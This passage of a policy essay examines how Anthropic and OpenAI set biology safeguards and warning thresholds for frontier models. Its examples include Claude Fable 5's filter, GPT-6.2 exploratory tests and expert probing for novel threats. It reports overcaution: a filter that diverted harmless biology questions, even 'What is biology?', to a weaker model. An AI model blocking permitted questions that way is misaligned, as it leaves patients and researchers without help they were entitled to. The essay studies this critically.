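Anthropic already has an intermediate level in practice. It applies broader biology safeguards to the general-access versions of Mythos 5 and 5.1 than to Claude Opus 5, although it places all three below CB-2. But it hasn't published a rule for when a model needs the broader safeguards. The RNA test can't explain the difference, because when Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, it described Opus 5 as the best earlier model on that test. Publishing the condition for this middle level would be a fairly small change, and outsiders could then predict what the company will do with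 its next model.

The imbalance in the evidence is partly justified, though, because a single step that an attacker really can't complete prevents the attack. Warning levels based on easy steps would be triggered constantly and provide little information. The proposal's focus on bottlenecks partly answers this objection, but someone still has to identify them, and a well-resourced team may face different bottlenecks from a novice.

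### The price of acting early

Warning levels will also produce false alarms. In the five-step example, suppose another model really helps enough with only two steps, and the test for each of the other three has a 20% chance of wrongly giving it credit. The rule of three steps out of five would restrict this model about 35% of the time.

Such restrictions can also affect harmless questions, as happened with Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5. When a filter detected certain biology questions, the system passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Even "What is biology?" reportedly triggered the filter. Anthropic had prioritized broad coverage over precision so it could launch the model sooner.

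Two months later, the company narrowed the filters. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. People trying to understand their symptoms or lab results are among the users who benefit. If the update removed only false alarms, at least about 85% of the questions the old filters caught were harmless.

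This drawback was fairly mild, since users still got an answer from a model that had been among the best in the world shortly before. It is more serious for researchers whose work needs the strongest model. Vetted scientists can use Mythos instead, but others may lose time on vaccines or crop protection, and such delays can also lead to deaths.

The case for acting on partial evidence is strongest when the response causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, such as passing some questions to a weaker model for two months. A company should want much better evidence before halting a model's development, which is more disruptive and harder to reverse. A series of warning levels would let the company set a different standard of proof for each of these decisions, which a single threshold with a single response does not allow.

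### OpenAI's tests without a danger mark

OpenAI faced similar uncertainty with GPT-6.2, which it released in November 2026. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's descriptions of several exploratory tests. In one, run by Sequitur Research, GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in reality. It had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, check the results and recover from mistakes, without further guidance after it started.

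OpenAI wrote that it does not yet have an "indicative threshold" for what would be concerning on this test, so the result can neither confirm a danger nor rule one out. Admitting this is better than inventing a threshold without evidence, but it leaves OpenAI free to decide what a score means after seeing it. The company could limit that freedom by using the results for GPT-6.2 to set a threshold before it tests the next model.

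Two other tests concern the scientific judgement and originality that Anthropic's experts found lacking in its models. EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods for prediction problems in biology, and it grades originality separately from accuracy. Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict if experiments will support a hypothesis, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Such tests could eventually replace some of the expert impressions behind verdicts like Anthropic's, though 21 results are very few. If each supplied one yes-or-no question with even odds, someone guessing at random would get at least 15 right about 4% of the time.

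OpenAI also relied on experts for the most sensitive question, inviting two leading pandemic scientists to test whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards would reveal ideas for new biological threats. They concluded that the model showed "weakness" in open-ended thinking about threats and struggled to combine known concepts into new ones. Anthropic's experts had found much the same in Claude. This agreement between separate experts is somewhat reassuring, although the two companies' models may lose this weakness at around the same time.

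However, OpenAI's experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge, whereas Anthropic's experts drew on their own knowledge to push the model further. Turner's excerpts are therefore some evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would not produce a new threat for someone who merely asked for one, but much weaker evidence about OpenAI's Critical threshold, which also covers help to experts. OpenAI kept the detailed findings secret because publishing them could be dangerous, so only someone with access to the unpublished report could check the experts' conclusion.
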